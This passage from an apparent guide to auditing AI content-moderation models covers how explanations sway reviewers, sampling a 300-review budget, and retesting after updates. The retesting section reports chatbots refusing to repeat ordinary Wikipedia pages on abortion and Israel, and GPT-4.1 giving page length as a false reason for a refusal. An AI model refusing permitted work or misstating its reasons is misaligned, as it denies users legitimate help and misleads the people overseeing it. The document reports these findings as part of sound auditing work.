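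Non-hateful tweets had an average rating of 3.16 without an explanation and 3.64 with a short argument that they were hateful. The average for hateful tweets fell from 3.96 to 3.57 with a short argument that they were not. Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, counting a tweet as misclassified if the majority view differed from that of an earlier group who had seen no explanation. Different people would have disagreed about some tweets anyway, especially as the original annotators had split on half the tweets. The changes in average ratings are therefore better evidence of persuasion than the 20% figure.

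Showing arguments for both sides barely affected the average ratings, though some people changed their verdicts. When both arguments were long, 69 of 300 people didn't scroll far enough to read them in full.

A newer experiment found a large benefit from showing both sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 ordinary users in Germany report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. For each person with help, the assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about another. Professional moderators might behave differently from these participants.

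| Assistance | Correct when the assistant was wrong | Correct when it was right | Median time when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 46% | 87% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 74% | 82% | 236 seconds |

The difference when the assistant was right could be due to chance. Suggestions that were wrong but plausible did the most damage. The single suggestion was already highlighted on the screen, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rationale from that of the highlighting.

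Explanations can also help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw its explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, the highest share of any group. But a reviewer who doesn't know the slang can't check a claim that "addys" means addresses the way a reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this effect.

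The evidence on experienced moderators is mostly about speed. *Explainability and Hate Speech* found that structured explanations saved them 1.34 seconds per post without reducing accuracy, and that 84% preferred having them. That saves less than seven minutes over 300 posts, so an audit can withhold the explanations at first. Each reviewer should record a verdict based on the post and the policy before reading the model's explanation to look for the cause of any error.

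### Dividing a budget of 300 reviews

The auditor starts with the policy, because its exceptions and undefined terms suggest what to test. For the marketplace, the auditor collects posts that ask about switching medication, offer free pills or use new names for drugs. Suppose the model judges 10,000 such posts in a week and the auditor can pay for 300 reviews. All the numbers in this example are invented.

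The auditor first draws 100 posts at random from the full 10,000, then takes the 100 remaining posts whose scores are closest to a threshold. A second model compares the explanation for each post still left with the post itself and the policy, and the auditor takes the 100 posts whose explanations seem most clearly wrong.

| Part of the budget | Posts reviewed | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
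| Low confidence | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Suspicious explanation | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Random | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| All reviews | 300 | 62 | 21% |

The 100 randomly selected posts contained eight errors, which implies about 800 among the week's 10,000 verdicts, with a 95% interval of roughly 400 to 1,500. This estimate is unbiased because every post had the same chance of selection. Applying the combined 21% error rate to the whole week would give about 2,100 errors, but that figure is biased because the auditor chose the other 200 posts expecting errors in them. If the auditor found a better way to choose suspicious posts, the error rate among them would rise even though the model hadn't changed.

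The random draw has to include posts that the other signals also pick out, or it will measure errors only among the rest. The auditor could include the other groups in the estimate by sampling at random within each group and weighting each result by group size, but not by reviewing only a group's most suspicious posts. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* similarly combines a sample chosen to contain many disputed comments with 24,965 comments drawn at random, and uses the random ones for estimates about ordinary traffic.

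If violations are as rare as in Majumdar and colleagues' random Bluesky posts, a random sample of 100 posts will contain about three, too few to estimate what share of violations the model misses. The auditor can learn more by sampling flagged and allowed posts separately and weighting the two results.

The explanations led to 24 errors that were not among the 100 least confident verdicts. To judge whether reading them was worth the effort, the auditor should compare that number with the errors in the next 100 posts on the confidence list. If those posts contain 26 errors, reading explanations took more effort and found two fewer errors. The auditor can check this in a later week by splitting the part of the budget used for explanations between the two methods.

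Explanations may still be worth reading for the 62 errors already found, because they can suggest a cause for each. If the explanation refers to "addys" as addresses, the auditor can replace the word with "Adderall" and run the post again. A corrected verdict supports the diagnosis, and the operator can then add "addys" to a glossary. If the explanation leaves out the exception for discussion, the auditor can test whether changing that exception changes the verdict. If it includes a rule for free pills that isn't in the policy, the policy may need a new sentence. A confidence score doesn't help the auditor choose among these fixes.

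### Retesting after a change

An error rate applies to one version of the model, one policy and one period. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly a model's behaviour can change. Every two weeks, the study's system asked chatbots to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages and counted refusals. It recorded increases that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, and in early September GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%.

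These percentages represent few pages. The rise on abortion came from two pages, so Dai and colleagues ran further tests on GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen. Asked 100 times to repeat the page "Abortion", GPT-4.1 never fully complied. It refused to repeat "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 attempts, although it had not refused that page in the regular check. A single run can therefore miss a change, so an auditor should run borderline posts several times before and after an update.

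The models' stated reasons would have been a poor guide to these changes. The main reason GPT-4.1 gave for refusing to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs was the page's length, but it repeated a longer page on more than 380 occasions. The study mostly measured chatbots refusing to repeat text, a different task from judging posts. OpenAI's moderation service, which the researchers also monitored, did not change between public updates.

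An operator that runs a downloaded model can prevent unannounced updates, but it still needs to retest the model after editing the policy. When Chance and Chang added definitions to a prompt, some models improved and others got worse. Changing the thresholds or the order of the rules is also a reason to retest. Users' language changes over time, so the auditor also needs to test on a regular schedule.

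Reusing the 300 labelled posts makes later tests less work. Suppose the auditor reruns the model on them after an update, and 18 verdicts change from right to wrong while four change from wrong to right. If the update had made the model neither better nor worse, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Comparing two separate random samples of 100 posts, one from before the update and one from after, would be much less sensitive, since a rise from eight errors to 14 could easily be chance. After a policy change, people first have to relabel any posts that the new wording affects.

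The saved posts can show that the model has changed, but not how often it now makes mistakes on the site. They include too many difficult cases and none of the words users have invented since the posts were saved. To estimate the new error rate, the auditor has to draw and label another random sample of current posts.
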